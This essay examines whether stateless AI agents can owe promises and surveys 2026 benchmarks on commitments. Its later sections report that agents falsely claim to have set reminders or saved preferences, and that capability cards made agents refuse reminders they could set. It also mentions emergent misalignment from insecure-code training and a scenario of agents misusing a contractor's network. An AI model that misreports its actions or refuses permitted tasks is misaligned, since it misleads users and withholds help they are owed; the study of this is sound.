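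Bertina and Shakeri (2026) argue in *Irresponsible Counselors* that a stateless model that gives harmful advice in one session isn't committed to correcting it in the next. They call it "technically empty" to say that a model has promised not to do something again. In their view, the memory in many products belongs to the surrounding infrastructure and isn't evidence of a unified subject inside.

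This argument has a weakness. If the promise is empty because the model is stateless, then a product that records the correction and supplies it to every later session should make the promise real. If that kind of memory doesn't count, then the argument rests entirely on the absence of a subject, and statelessness adds little. Being external shouldn't disqualify the records, since Otto's notebook is outside his head too. Bertina and Shakeri could answer that other people control an agent's records, as in the case of Dana's shop. But that is an objection to who holds the records, and a shop could in principle give up some of its control over them.

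Other critics point to deficits unrelated to storage. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models can't learn or understand causal relations, and therefore can't understand other minds, which speech acts require. The causal premise is hard to reconcile with the fact that models routinely find and fix software bugs. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication requires speakers to reflect on their own norms and revise them. According to *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots don't do this, although they adapt to what users write.

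Against all these critics, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that an AI system could be accountable, and that we could tell from its behavior. He thinks that commitment to a norm involves more than conforming to it. Someone committed to a norm may break it, but she will accept criticism and try to do better. He proposes that a system is committed to a goal if and only if, when its internal limits change, it can switch to a strategy that still pursues the goal as well as its resources allow. For instance, a bookkeeper who cares about accuracy will check her sums twice when she is tired.

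Losing access to the past is a limit of this sort. An agent that learned that its sessions start empty, and then wrote down its promises or stopped making ones it couldn't record, would show some of what Fleig-Goldstein is looking for. An agent with a flawless memory store might never face this test. So on his view, a system should be judged by how it copes with a poor memory. He also thinks a theory of AI responsibility must specify which limits excuse a failure, and that whether a limit does so depends partly on whether it can change.

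### The shop's promise in the agent's words

Dana may not mind if the agent can't owe her anything, as long as the shop does. On the proxy view, the agent speaks for someone else, and the promise is theirs. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, proposes that law or convention could assign responsibility for artificial speech in this way. He considers it absurd to hold a computer system itself accountable for a promise.

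*What Might Machines Mean?* (Green and Michel, 2022) explains how speaking by proxy works. When a spokesperson announces that the city council approves money for a new bus station, the council is doing the approving, even if the spokesperson voted against it. Similarly, an official who writes to a taxpayer demanding an unpaid $198 makes the demand on behalf of the state of Missouri. It is enough that the official has authority to speak for the state (the principal) and stays within the state's existing commitments. The official doesn't need the complex communicative intentions that philosophers often require of a speaker.

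Green and Michel imagine two automated systems for policing drivers. One posts speeding fines based on camera readings. The other is a team of police robots that stop drivers, ask about their circumstances, and choose between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. Green and Michel doubt that the camera system asserts anything, although it conveys information. But they think the robots could assert and warn, because the best explanation of their behaviour would be that they have beliefs and objectives.

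It is easier to have an objective than an intention, because you can have an objective while being far from confident of achieving it. This makes it easier to attribute objectives than intentions to a stateless agent, which may have little reason for confidence about Friday. Dana's agent is also more like the robots than the cameras, because it answers her questions and adapts its offers to them.

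If the agent is a proxy, giving it a memory wouldn't change who owes Dana Monday's price. A spokesperson may forget an announcement by the next morning, but the council still has to pay for the bus station. But memory would make the agent a better proxy. Green and Michel, following Nickel, normally expect a proxy to be able to represent its principal's intentions accurately. The agent represented the shop badly on Thursday when it quoted a price that contradicted what the shop had already undertaken, but this didn't change the shop's obligation.

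Accounts differ on who the principal is. For speech acts governed by moral principles, Green and Michel suggest tracing the moral evaluation back to the machine's designers. That seems wrong for a price promise, where the obvious candidate is the shop that sells the raincoats rather than the company that trained the model.

Authority is a more serious difficulty. If the shop never allowed its agent to hold prices, the agent had no authority to make Monday's promise. Green and Michel give sufficient but not necessary conditions for speaking as a proxy, so their account doesn't settle whether the shop owes anything. This is a gap in the account, because Dana is most likely to complain when the agent has said something it shouldn't have.

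### Does the proxy view leave a gap?

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts the proxy view for simple transactions. If you order chocolate through Alexa and receive socks, Amazon, not Alexa, owes you an apology. But he thinks the view fails for systems that keep learning after you buy them.

Löhr's example is "Alexa 2.0", an imaginary assistant that needs about a year to adapt to its owner. You tell it to turn the oven on at six, and you come home to cold food. It promises to buy you a new product as soon as it becomes available, but doesn't. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong and say the device still has to learn. They can't explain the failure, and nobody at the company could have predicted or controlled it. If the errors went on for many months, Amazon would be liable for selling a defective product. Until then, Löhr argues, it would be inappropriate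 to resent Amazon for the broken promise. A promisee is entitled to hold someone to account, but here there seems to be no one, and Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

Löhr concludes that we face a dilemma. We could say that chatbots don't really speak, but then we have no language for describing what they do when they "promise" or "order" things. Or we could widen our notion of responsibility to cover the chatbot itself, which he finds more attractive.

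Memory can't close Löhr's gap, because the gap arises even with Alexa 2.0, which adapts to its owner over many months. Memory may even help create the gap. Amazon loses control because the device keeps changing in response to its owner, whereas Dana's agent has fixed weights and receives only what the shop's software sends it. The shop therefore can't tell Dana that its agent is still adapting to her. A smaller gap might remain, since the shop can't predict every sentence the agent will write, but by Löhr's own reasoning, the proxy view suits a stateless agent better than one that learns.

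He also infers too quickly that a company doesn't owe what it can't control. A shop that promises delivery by Friday can't control the traffic, but it still owes the customer a parcel. Similarly, whether Amazon owes you the new product should depend on what it told customers the assistant would do for them. Amazon might be less blameworthy if it can't explain a particular failure, but as we saw with forgotten promises, a promisor can be blameless and still have to put things right.

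We may not have to choose between the two sides of his dilemma, either. The lecture *Responsibility gaps meet Wittgenstein* distinguishes a practice in which a model's output counts as speech from one in which it doesn't, and holds that neither is more correct. Dana might say "your agent promised me this price" to the manager and "your software produced a wrong sentence" in a bug report. But this doesn't settle which practice the manager should follow when Dana wants to pay that price.

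If we widened responsibility so that Dana could demand an answer from the agent itself, the agent would need a record of Monday. Löhr describes conversation as partly keeping score of who said what and when, and an agent that has lost this record can't answer for its part in the conversation. But memory wouldn't be enough. Some of the philosophers Löhr quotes suggest that sanctions work on a speaker only if listeners keep track of its credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. A memory store could make an agent sensitive to having let Dana down before, but if the agent has no interests, losing her trust isn't bad for it.

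### Commitment as a public relation

Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, points out that we often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote an email that promises us something. If a promise requires the speaker's intention, we may have to stop treating emailed promises as promises. Cousens suggests that the force of an utterance comes instead from what it adds to the conversational score. What the speaker intended, or whether the speaker had intentions at all, would then matter much less.

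Computer scientists had practical reasons for a similar idea. Munindar Singh distinguished psychological commitment, which is internal to an agent, from social commitment, which one party has towards another. In his retrospective, *Commitments for MAS* (multiagent systems), he recalls that AI researchers resisted the social kind. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, he argues that the meaning of messages between independently built programs shouldn't depend on the programs' beliefs and intentions, because nobody can determine all of them in a uniform way. But anyone with access to the messages and payments can check whether a buyer has paid.

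In this tradition, a commitment has the form

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent),

which means that the debtor owes it to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. The debtor is the promisor and the creditor is the promisee. For Dana's raincoat, we could write

C(agent, Dana, Dana orders by Friday, Dana gets Monday's price).

Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, shows how such a commitment develops. Until Dana orders, it is active but conditional, and it expires if Friday passes without an order. If she orders in time, the condition is met and the agent owes her Monday's price outright. The commitment is then satisfied if she gets that price and violated if she never does. On this account, Thursday's session misinformed Dana about a commitment that was still in force, but quoting the higher price did not in itself violate the commitment, because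 the shop still had time to honour it.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to releasing an assistant that serves a whole team from its promises. If the assistant promises Alice that it will book a room, Alice can release it from the promise, and so can anyone she names or the operator's policy authorises. Alice's manager can't do so merely by outranking her. These rules depend on who said what to whom, not on the assistant's state of mind.

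They don't mention its memory either. If commitments are public in this way, Dana's copy of the chat can prove that one exists even when the agent has no record of it. A memory store would make the agent more likely to act on the commitment, but it wouldn't affect whether the commitment exists.

But we can apply the formula only after we have named a debtor, and a programmer could name even a vending machine. We could name the shop, but Tang and colleagues point to a standard result in this field that one agent can't directly commit another. So the agent's words alone don't make the shop a debtor, and we still have to ask whether the agent had authority to speak for the shop.

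To say what makes an entry count, we need an account of the practice behind it. In the philosopher Robert Brandom's scorekeeping view, people in a conversation keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements. Having a commitment means having a certain standing among people who can challenge you and hold you to it. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that language models have no such standing. People assess what a model writes and may rely on it, but the model doesn't undertake commitments, and only the people involved are accountable for what happens. He argues that standing is a position in a practice, so a system can't acquire it just by becoming more capable. Presumably, a better memory wouldn't be enough either. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such standing.

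People who agree that commitments are public can still disagree about whether Dana's agent can take one on. In Singh's scheme, the agent can be a debtor as soon as the system's rules allow it, whereas Fenoglio would ask whether anyone holds it to a commitment. His question seems more useful to Dana, because she can't collect much from a debtor with no money and nothing to lose.

Still, Fenoglio separates standing from ability a little too sharply. Communities usually have reasons for giving someone a standing, and a good one is that they can keep track of what they have undertaken to do. A shop would be foolish to let an agent settle refunds by itself if it lost track of each one by the next day. Memory could therefore help an AI system qualify for a standing, though memory alone could never give it one.

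Memory is therefore only one of several things the agent lacks, and probably not the decisive one. A company that loses its record of a ten-year guarantee is still bound by it. And if Dana's shop saved the full text of Monday's chat and supplied it to each later session, the agent could repeat its promise exactly on Thursday and give her the right price. We would still have to ask whether it was keeping its own promise or carrying out the shop's.

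## Which entity would hold the obligation?

If the shop's agent owes Dana Monday's price, then some entity promised her that price on Monday, still exists when she returns on Thursday, and can affect what she is charged. The phrase "the agent" doesn't identify that entity, because it could mean the trained model, a copy of it running on a machine, one conversation, the helpful character that talks to Dana, or everything the shop has installed.

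Philosophers call the choice among such candidates the individuation problem. Most of them want to know which entity, if any, has a mind or could be harmed. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) surveys their answers and adds two new ones. A company can owe a debt without having a mind, so the best answer to the philosophers' question may not be the best answer for Dana. But we can still learn a lot from the debate about what lasts from Monday to Thursday.

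| Candidate | Did it make the promise? | Does it exist on Thursday? | Can it act on the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | They produced the words, as they do for every business using the model | Yes | Only through a session |
| Running copy on a machine | Perhaps only part of it | Perhaps, but serving other people | Only if it happens to handle Dana's session |
| Conversation | Yes | Only if the shop resumes it | Yes, with a pricing tool |
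| Persona | Arguably | Depends on whether a persona can span conversations | Only through a session |
| Model, scaffold and store together | Yes | Yes, if it can survive changes to its parts | Yes, with a pricing tool |

### Weights and machines

The weights are the easiest candidate to rule out, even though they last longest. On Thursday the same model may be serving customers of a rival shop. If the weights owed Dana a cheap raincoat, the rival's agent would owe her one too. Beckmann and Butlin summarise the philosopher David Chalmers's other reasons for denying that we talk to the model itself: a model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs and desires fits it.

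A copy of the model running on particular hardware is at least concrete, but if such copies hold the obligation, the promise to Dana could have several debtors, each of which had also made promises to strangers. A provider may process her first message in New York, her second in Texas and her third in California, and a single chip can handle many people's conversations at once.

### One conversation

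A better candidate is the virtual instance, philosophers' term for the model as it runs on one conversation, regardless of which hardware it runs on. Monday's virtual instance made the promise to Dana and made no promises to anyone else. Chalmers prefers a slightly different entity, the thread, which continues even if the provider switches the conversation to another model partway through.

Jonathan Birch thinks nothing persists even this long. A model computes each small piece of text in a separate "forward pass". Beckmann and Butlin report his view that successive passes share only the transcript and similar weights, which is too little to make them states of one lasting subject. He calls the character we seem to be talking to a "persisting interlocutor illusion". If he is right, whatever wrote "I will hold the price" no longer existed when "until Friday" appeared, so it could not have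 made the whole promise.

Beckmann and Butlin answer by describing what passes between these steps. Whenever a model processes a piece of text, components called attention heads compute a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the information. The software keeps both in a cache. At a later piece of text, each head forms a query, compares it with the stored keys and draws most heavily on the values that match best. In Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, the prediction made at the 101st piece draws on

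8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions = 64,000 connections,

each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information works rather like an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a feature representing "rabbit" became active before the model had written the first word of the line, and it then steered the words towards that ending.

So Birch is wrong if he means that only the transcript connects one pass to the next. He could still deny that the other connections are psychological. For Dana, though, it matters more whether they can survive the end of a session.

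An instance may be able to persist across a gap between conversations, though indirectly. When a conversation moves to a new server, the provider usually doesn't copy the cache. Instead, the same model rereads the transcript and computes almost exactly the same internal states. Beckmann and Butlin say we can regard the result either as a new instance that has reconstructed its predecessor's history or as the old instance after an interruption. A gap of three days seems unlikely to make a difference. If the shop resends Monday's full transcript to the same model on Thursday, it may well bring back the instance that made the promise. If it supplies only a one-line note from a memory store, a new instance reads about a promise that another instance made. If the shop switched models on Wednesday, even the full transcript produces a new mind on Beckmann and Butlin's view, although the thread,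 in Chalmers's sense, continues.

These distinctions may matter a great deal for the welfare of AI systems, but it would be strange if they determined whether Dana could get her raincoat at Monday's price. She can't tell whether the shop re-sent a transcript or a summary, and she has no reason to care.

It also helps Dana little if Monday's instance still exists. Alexander and Simon (2026) point out in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that, on many leading theories, an AI system can survive suspension if someone preserves its weights and state. A conversation that the shop saved on Monday and never reopened might therefore still exist on Thursday, but it couldn't do anything for Dana while suspended.

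### The character that made the promise

Perhaps Dana's promise came from the helpful assistant persona that the model was playing. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable profile of dispositions that we can recognise again and interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They argue that personas are more than passing performances, because researchers can now find some of the mechanisms behind them.

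Researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it unexpectedly began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Later work traced such changes to persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Training on bad code had pushed models along an "evil" direction. In another study, three models each played 275 roles. In one model, just four dimensions captured 70% of the variation between roles. In all three, the main dimension ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon.

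Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on how a persona lasts through a conversation. They used a conversation that had led the model Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as conscious. They asked it ten times who it was, and it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then altered the cached traces of the persona in the model's earlier turns, without changing the text, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. This is preliminary evidence from one model, but it suggests that a model partly recovers its persona by attending to its own past activity.

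These findings motivate two views. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. If a long conversation pushed Dana's agent out of its assistant persona, the mind that made her promise would be gone, although Dana would still be talking to the same software about the same raincoat. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed drastically after an iron rod went through his head. Most people think that Gage survived, and any creditors he had would still have held him to his debts.

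On the model-persona view, one mind is present wherever a given model adopts a given persona. Dana's helpful assistant therefore exists on Thursday, though it doesn't remember her, and it also works for the rival shop. Beckmann and Butlin accept that such a mind could believe one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another, since its branches have different experiences. It is harder to accept that each branch is bound by every other branch's promises when it has no way to find out what they are.

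### Why a memory store may not be enough

The remaining candidate is the whole system of model, scaffold and store. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, doubt that even this system is a lasting agent. They think an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, stay the same within a session, persist across sessions and not contradict itself. Language models make all of this difficult because their output depends partly on chance and can change sharply with small changes in a prompt's wording.

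In their view, adding a memory store doesn't solve the problem because memory is "just another form of context". The model gets more text to read but may still contradict it. Stores also make agents harder to count, since two agents can use the same model and read overlapping files, and a single agent can switch files. Suppose Dana's shop runs a sales agent and a returns agent on one model with one customer file. If the sales agent promised her the price and she asks the returns agent for it, it is unclear whether she has asked the agent that owes it to her.

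The counting problem is a real difficulty for the view that the agent itself holds the obligation. The argument from statelessness is weaker, because a product can carry information between sessions even though the model inside it remains stateless.

Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that people and companies change too. They answer that a person persists regardless of how anyone describes her, and that a company persists because of reliable legal practices. But if legal practices can keep a company the same entity while everything inside it changes, they might do the same for an AI system.

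### Recalling a promise and acting on it

Even if the whole system persists and has a record of Dana's promise, it may fail to use that record when it quotes her a price. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) gives a precise account of this failure. Its examples are an agent's name, role and safety constraints, but the same analysis applies to a promise.

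To quote the right price, the agent needs three pieces of information: that Dana has Monday's price (g₁), that it lasts until Friday (g₂), and that the present customer is Dana (g₃). Let s₀, s₁, …, s_Δ be the states of the system over a series of small steps, such as calls to the model and searches of the store. A piece of information is active in a state if it is present in a way that can affect what the model does next. There are then two things we could check:

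- Occurrence: for each gᵢ, there is some step j at which gᵢ is active in sⱼ.
- Co-instantiation: there is a single step j at which g₁, g₂ and g₃ are all active in sⱼ.

Co-instantiation implies occurrence, but not the other way round. An agent that looked up the price at one step, the expiry date at the next and the customer's name at a third would satisfy only occurrence. It could answer every question correctly if we asked about each item separately, yet it would never hold all three at once.

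Perrier and Bennett score each condition by how often it holds over many such series. An agent that needs two items, one active only at even steps and the other only at odd steps, scores 1 for occurrence and 0 for co-instantiation. They also prove that retrieving more records can lower the co-instantiation score, because a long retrieved passage may push something else out of the model's limited input. Dana's agent, for example, might fetch the raincoat's washing instructions and lose the expiry date. Today's large context windows make this less likely, but as we saw, crowding them still hurts recall.

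Even co-instantiation is too weak for promises, because all three items could be active together at one step and gone by the next, when the agent quotes the price. Dana needs them to be active at the step when the agent decides. If we look only at that step, the two conditions are equivalent.

The 2026 paper contains theorems but no measurements. The closest results come from small tests that Perrier and Bennett ran on GPT-4o-mini, a model far weaker than current ones, and reported in *Agent Identity Evals* (2025). They scored how stable an agent's identity was, then had it fill in a plan while another model inserted irrelevant text. In one experiment, the agent got a perfect score for persistence both with and without a retrieval memory, but it planned worse with the memory. In a separate set of five experiments, the agent scored zero every time for reliably stating its name and role, though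 Perrier and Bennett say the scoring rule may have been too strict. The planning result is what we would expect if an agent can recall information without using it. But the tests didn't record which information was active at each step, so we can't tell whether that was the cause.

Perrier and Bennett treat co-instantiation as one requirement for an agent to keep its identity. That requirement is too strict for obligations. A man who can recite his wedding vows but never thinks of them when they matter is a bad husband, but he is still married and bound by those vows.

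### Must the bearer remember?

On a simple reading, John Locke's account of personal identity seems to imply that someone other than Thursday's agent made Monday's promise. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he held that a person extends back in time as far as her consciousness of past thoughts and actions. Thursday's session has no consciousness of Monday, or anything resembling it. Locke had responsibility in mind, since he called "person" a forensic term, one that concerns actions and their merit.

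Thomas Reid objected to Locke's test with an example. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, becomes an officer, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy.

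Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses a way to avoid this problem. A person can persist through overlapping chains of psychological connections, which include intentions, beliefs and character traits as well as memories, even if no memory reaches all the way back. The general is connected to the boy through the officer. Dana's agent had no such intermediate stage, so nothing carried the promise from Monday's session to Thursday's unless the shop kept a record and supplied it.

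Locke himself thought the law could justly punish a sober man for what he did when drunk, even if he can't remember it, because a court can't tell real ignorance from pretence. This reasoning applies even more strongly to a shop that controls its agent's memory. If promises lapsed when forgotten, the shop could cancel one by deleting a file.

Parfit also thought that psychological connections come in degrees, and that this might affect what we owe. If a convict is only weakly connected to himself at the time of the crime, perhaps he deserves less punishment, and Parfit thought we could defend a similar view about commitments. He imagines a young Russian who will inherit large estates and means to give them to the peasants. The young man fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it,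 even if he later begs her to, and asks her to regard the man who begs as someone else. When he does beg, she may well feel that he can't release her, because she made her promise to the young man.

In the Russian's case, the person who changes is the one who received the promise, whereas in Dana's case it is the agent that gave it. If a promise weakened as the promisor changed, the loss would fall on Dana, who has not changed her mind. That is a good reason not to let the strength of a commercial promise depend on how much of the promisor's psychology survives.

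Copying is another problem for any view that ties the debt to memory. Suppose the shop sends Monday's transcript to two sessions at once. Both then have the same apparent memory of promising Dana the price, but she can't demand two raincoats at that price. If the sessions owe her one raincoat jointly, as two partners can owe one loan, each needs to know whether the other has already supplied it. They would then have to share a record, and the larger system would again be what holds the obligation.

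### Companies and notebooks

Companies seem to show how such a system could stay bound by an obligation. Everyone who worked for a company when it signed a contract may have left by the time payment is due, but their successors can look up what the company owes in the files, and somebody has the job of paying it. In the shop's system, a memory store could serve as the files, and each new session could take over from the last.

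However, a company that loses its records still owes the money. Records help it to pay, but it is a debtor because the law recognises it as a single party with its own assets. Nobody has recognised Dana's agent in this way, and it owns nothing. So the comparison explains why the *shop* is still bound on Thursday, if it was bound on Monday. The agent is at most like an assistant who has since left.

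Clark and Chalmers's Otto looks like a better model for the agent itself, because his notebook serves as his memory without any help from company law, although a shop can take away or rewrite its agent's notebook. Clark and Chalmers also suggest, more tentatively, that an entry should be there because Otto once consciously endorsed it. A line the shop wrote in the agent's name would fail this test.

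A more serious objection is that a notebook can only extend the memory of someone who already exists, as Otto does. If he lost it, he would still have his body, his habits and his love of museums, and his friends would know whom to help. If Dana's agent lost its memory store, all that would remain from Monday would be a set of weights that serves thousands of businesses and some instructions that the shop wrote.

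A defender of the agent could reply that the agent is the model, scaffold and store working together, so the store was never an addition to it. But then no part of the system corresponds to Otto, and the shop can replace the parts one by one. We would need some practice that settled whether it was still the same system, as company law does for companies.

### A company run by AI agents

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose to create such a practice by law. They imagine that in 2030 you let Claude speed up your home internet. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because something in this group has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the models no longer exist, and none of the rest admits to deciding to use the network.

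Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity the law would need to establish. Thin identity connects each action of an AI system to a human principal, the person or organisation it acts for. It serves much the same purpose as the rules that make banks check who their customers are. Thick identity distinguishes the AI agents themselves, by sorting models, copies and conversations into lasting units with coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity isn't enough, because people who use AI agents can't foresee or supervise everything the agents do. The law will therefore sometimes have to give the agents their own incentives, which works only if the penalty reaches the right agent. If Anna is punished whenever her twin sister Betty misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, the punishment won't make Betty behave better.

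Their solution to both problems is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp". Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Identifiable humans would own it, which supplies thin identity, but AI systems would run it. The system in charge would hold a secret digital key and could issue limited permissions to others, such as permission to spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with the A-corp could check these permissions against a public register. An action would count as the A-corp's if it carried valid credentials, whichever model or copy took it.

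Thick identity is supposed to emerge from the A-corp's need for money. An AI system needs computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp's assets pay for it. The system holding the key would therefore share control only with systems whose goals it trusted. A-corps that chose badly would waste their assets and fail, leaving those that behave like single agents with coherent goals. This is a prediction about markets that don't exist yet, and it assumes either that AI systems can judge one another's goals reasonably well or that failures will be minor enough to learn from.

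The proposal handles the promise to Dana well. Suppose an A-corp sold the raincoats, and Monday's session had permission to hold prices for up to a week. The session's signed promise would bind the A-corp, and Dana could prove it on Thursday to a session that had no record of her. Arbel and colleagues point out that commitments would outlast the instance that made them. Because the debtor would be a legal person, nobody would need to decide whether Monday's session and Thursday's were the same agent, or even whether an AI system can make a promise.

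An ordinary shop might gain little from this, since Dana already knows which shop she dealt with. An A-corp could also forget in practice. Its log would show what each session had signed, but somebody would still have to arrange for Thursday's session to read it before quoting a price.

Like other companies, an A-corp could also come to an end. Alexander and Simon note that a state can dissolve the corporate persons it creates but can't revoke a human being's personhood. The greater risk for customers is probably that the A-corp runs out of money. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so the owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, although courts could make them pay if they had left the A-corp with too little money. Without such a ruling, Dana might not get Monday's price even if she knew who owed it to her.

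## How do current AI agents handle their own commitments?

Dana counted on Monday's price because of something an agent wrote, whichever entity owes it to her. In 2026, several research groups tested how often agents make such commitments and whether they act on them later. A commitment can go wrong when the agent makes it, while the agent is supposed to be keeping it, or when somebody cancels it. Models that do well at one of these stages often do badly at another.

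### Promising what nothing can carry out

Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests that invite a promise to do something later, such as reminding the user to pay the rent tomorrow. They examined only the reply, since a promise that the agent has no means of keeping is already empty when the agent makes it.

They ran every request in five setups. In the first, the agent had no tools. In the second, it had a clock, a calculator and a document search, none of which lets it act later. The other three each added one thing to the second setup: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between sessions, or a way to pass work to human staff. The main tests used four small open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They ran the same tests separately on OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol.

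A promise can be empty for three reasons. In a capability failure, the agent cannot do what it promises, as when Dana's agent promises a price it cannot set. In a temporal failure, the agent promises to act at a time when it won't be running, and it has no scheduler to start it. This would have been the problem if the agent had told Dana that it would check on her parcel on Thursday. In an agentive failure, the agent promises that somebody else will act ("a colleague will call you") but has no way to ask them.

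Tang and colleagues also counted two failures that are not empty promises. One is a false claim of action, such as "reminder set" when the agent has set no reminder. The other is an unanchored promise, where the agent has the right tool but doesn't use it. If Dana's agent has a memory store, writes that it will remember her allergy and saves a note in the same turn, its commitment is anchored. If it writes the same sentence and saves nothing, the commitment is unanchored. (The test checked only that the agent called a suitable tool, so a reminder for the wrong day would still count as anchored.)

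With no tools and no information about their runtime, the four small models failed in 45.9% of replies, making empty promises in 37.2% and false claims in 8.7%. The best of them, Qwen3.5 9B, failed in 35.5% and the worst, Ministral 3 14B, in 59.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, and it made no false claims in its 5,860 replies across all setups. It usually said it couldn't do what the user wanted, or explained how the user could do it.

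The models did worst on requests to remember something for next time. Without tools, the small models failed in 82% of their replies to these requests, probably because "I'll remember that" is a natural reply. Dana's remark about latex invites the same reply. A memory store only partly solved the problem, since in 10.4% of replies the models said they had saved a preference when they hadn't.

When the small models had no tools, telling them that they were customer support agents for a utility company lowered their failure rate to 30.6%. But they also made more promises on other people's behalf. Agentive failures made up 27.3% of their promises, compared with 1.3% for a general assistant. These failures disappeared when the agent could open a ticket for human staff.

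GPT-6.1 Sol also judged every reply, including its own, so its 4.4% deserves more caution than the other figures. To check its judgments, two people labelled 300 of the small models' replies. GPT-6.1 Sol had flagged 92% of the failures they found, but they disagreed with about three in ten of the failures it flagged. Even if it was wrong in all such cases, the small models would still have failed in at least 31.5% of replies.

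The 45.9% rate also covers only requests that invite a promise, over half of which came from templates the researchers wrote. The small models failed less often on requests taken from voice-assistant commands (26.2%) and from customer support (12.0%). Tang and colleagues estimate that about 49,000 replies by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024 contained only 0.4 empty promises per thousand. Few users at the time were asking chatbots to do something later, whereas a shop's customers do ask about deliveries and price holds.

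### Three ways to prevent empty promises

The simplest fix Tang and colleagues tried was to add a few facts to the agent's instructions, for example that it runs only when the user sends a message. The second was a "capability card", which adds orders, such as to call the scheduler immediately if the user wants something done later and otherwise to promise nothing. In the third, an automatic checker reads each finished reply, and the model rewrites any reply the checker flags.

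| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Refusals of possible tasks, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| State the facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Capability card | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

These figures are for the small models as general assistants. (The last two rows apply the changes that Tang and colleagues report to the figures in the first.)

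Stating the facts nearly halved failures when the agent had no tools, but made no overall difference when it had a scheduler. An agent that learns it won't be running tomorrow can honestly refuse instead of saying "I'll remind you." But an agent with a scheduler needs to call it to do what the user asked, and the facts don't include an instruction to do so. The results by type of request support this explanation. With a scheduler, stating the facts reduced failures from 62% to 50% on requests to remember something, which a scheduler can't help with, but failures rose by one to three percentage points on reminders, monitoring and later deliveries, which it can help with.

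The capability card prevented most empty promises, but it also led models to refuse reminders they could have set. Rewriting flagged replies prevented more empty promises and led to fewer of these refusals. But the same checker flagged the replies and scored the rewritten ones, so its mistakes probably make rewriting look more effective than it was. Rewriting also can't add a missing tool call. Dana would get an honest answer instead of a false promise, which is better, but nobody would check on her parcel.

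Even when agents have the right tool, they sometimes make a promise without making the tool call it needs. With a scheduler, the small models failed to make the call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, compared with 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. These figures exclude replies that mainly asked the user for details.

A model that promises too much without tools may be the better choice once it has them. Llama 3.1 8B failed in half its replies without tools, but with a scheduler it made a tool call for the request in 77% of replies, compared with under half for the other small models. Qwen3.5 9B was the most careful without tools, but with a scheduler it refused 15% of the tasks it could have done.

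### Acting at the right time

An agent that has made a promise it can keep and still has a record of it needs prospective memory to act when the time comes. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people go through an imaginary week while remembering errands. This version has 80 steps and 81 scored tasks. At each step, the model chooses an everyday activity, such as making coffee, and decides whether any earlier task is now due. Some tasks are due at a set time and others when something happens, and the menu of actions includes decoys. For some tasks, the model has to look for the cue itself, for example by checking whether an appointment has opened up on a website.

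The score has to penalise agents that forget tasks as well as agents that do everything all the time. If TP is the number of due actions the agent took, FP the number it took that weren't due, and FN the number of due actions it missed, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

An agent that does six of ten due tasks, and two that aren't due, scores 12/(12 + 2 + 4), or about 67%.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight setups. In the best setup, which let the agent decide whether to receive periodic nudges to check for new information, the models averaged 65.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%. (The abstract gives 65.1% as GPT-5.4's score, but the tables show it is the average.) In every setup, the models on average completed no more than half of the tasks carried over from an earlier day, and no more than half of those that somebody had since changed. These models are no longer the strongest available,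 so the figures probably understate what agents can do in late 2026.

Extra reminders didn't reliably help. When the software automatically reminded agents every 30 minutes, they took 489 wrong actions instead of 178, and the average score fell to 57.8%. Teams of agents checked for new information far more often than single agents but scored only 45.2%. A running to-do list kept wrong actions to a minimum, but agents with one completed slightly fewer of the tasks carried over from earlier days (21 of 56, against 25 without a list).

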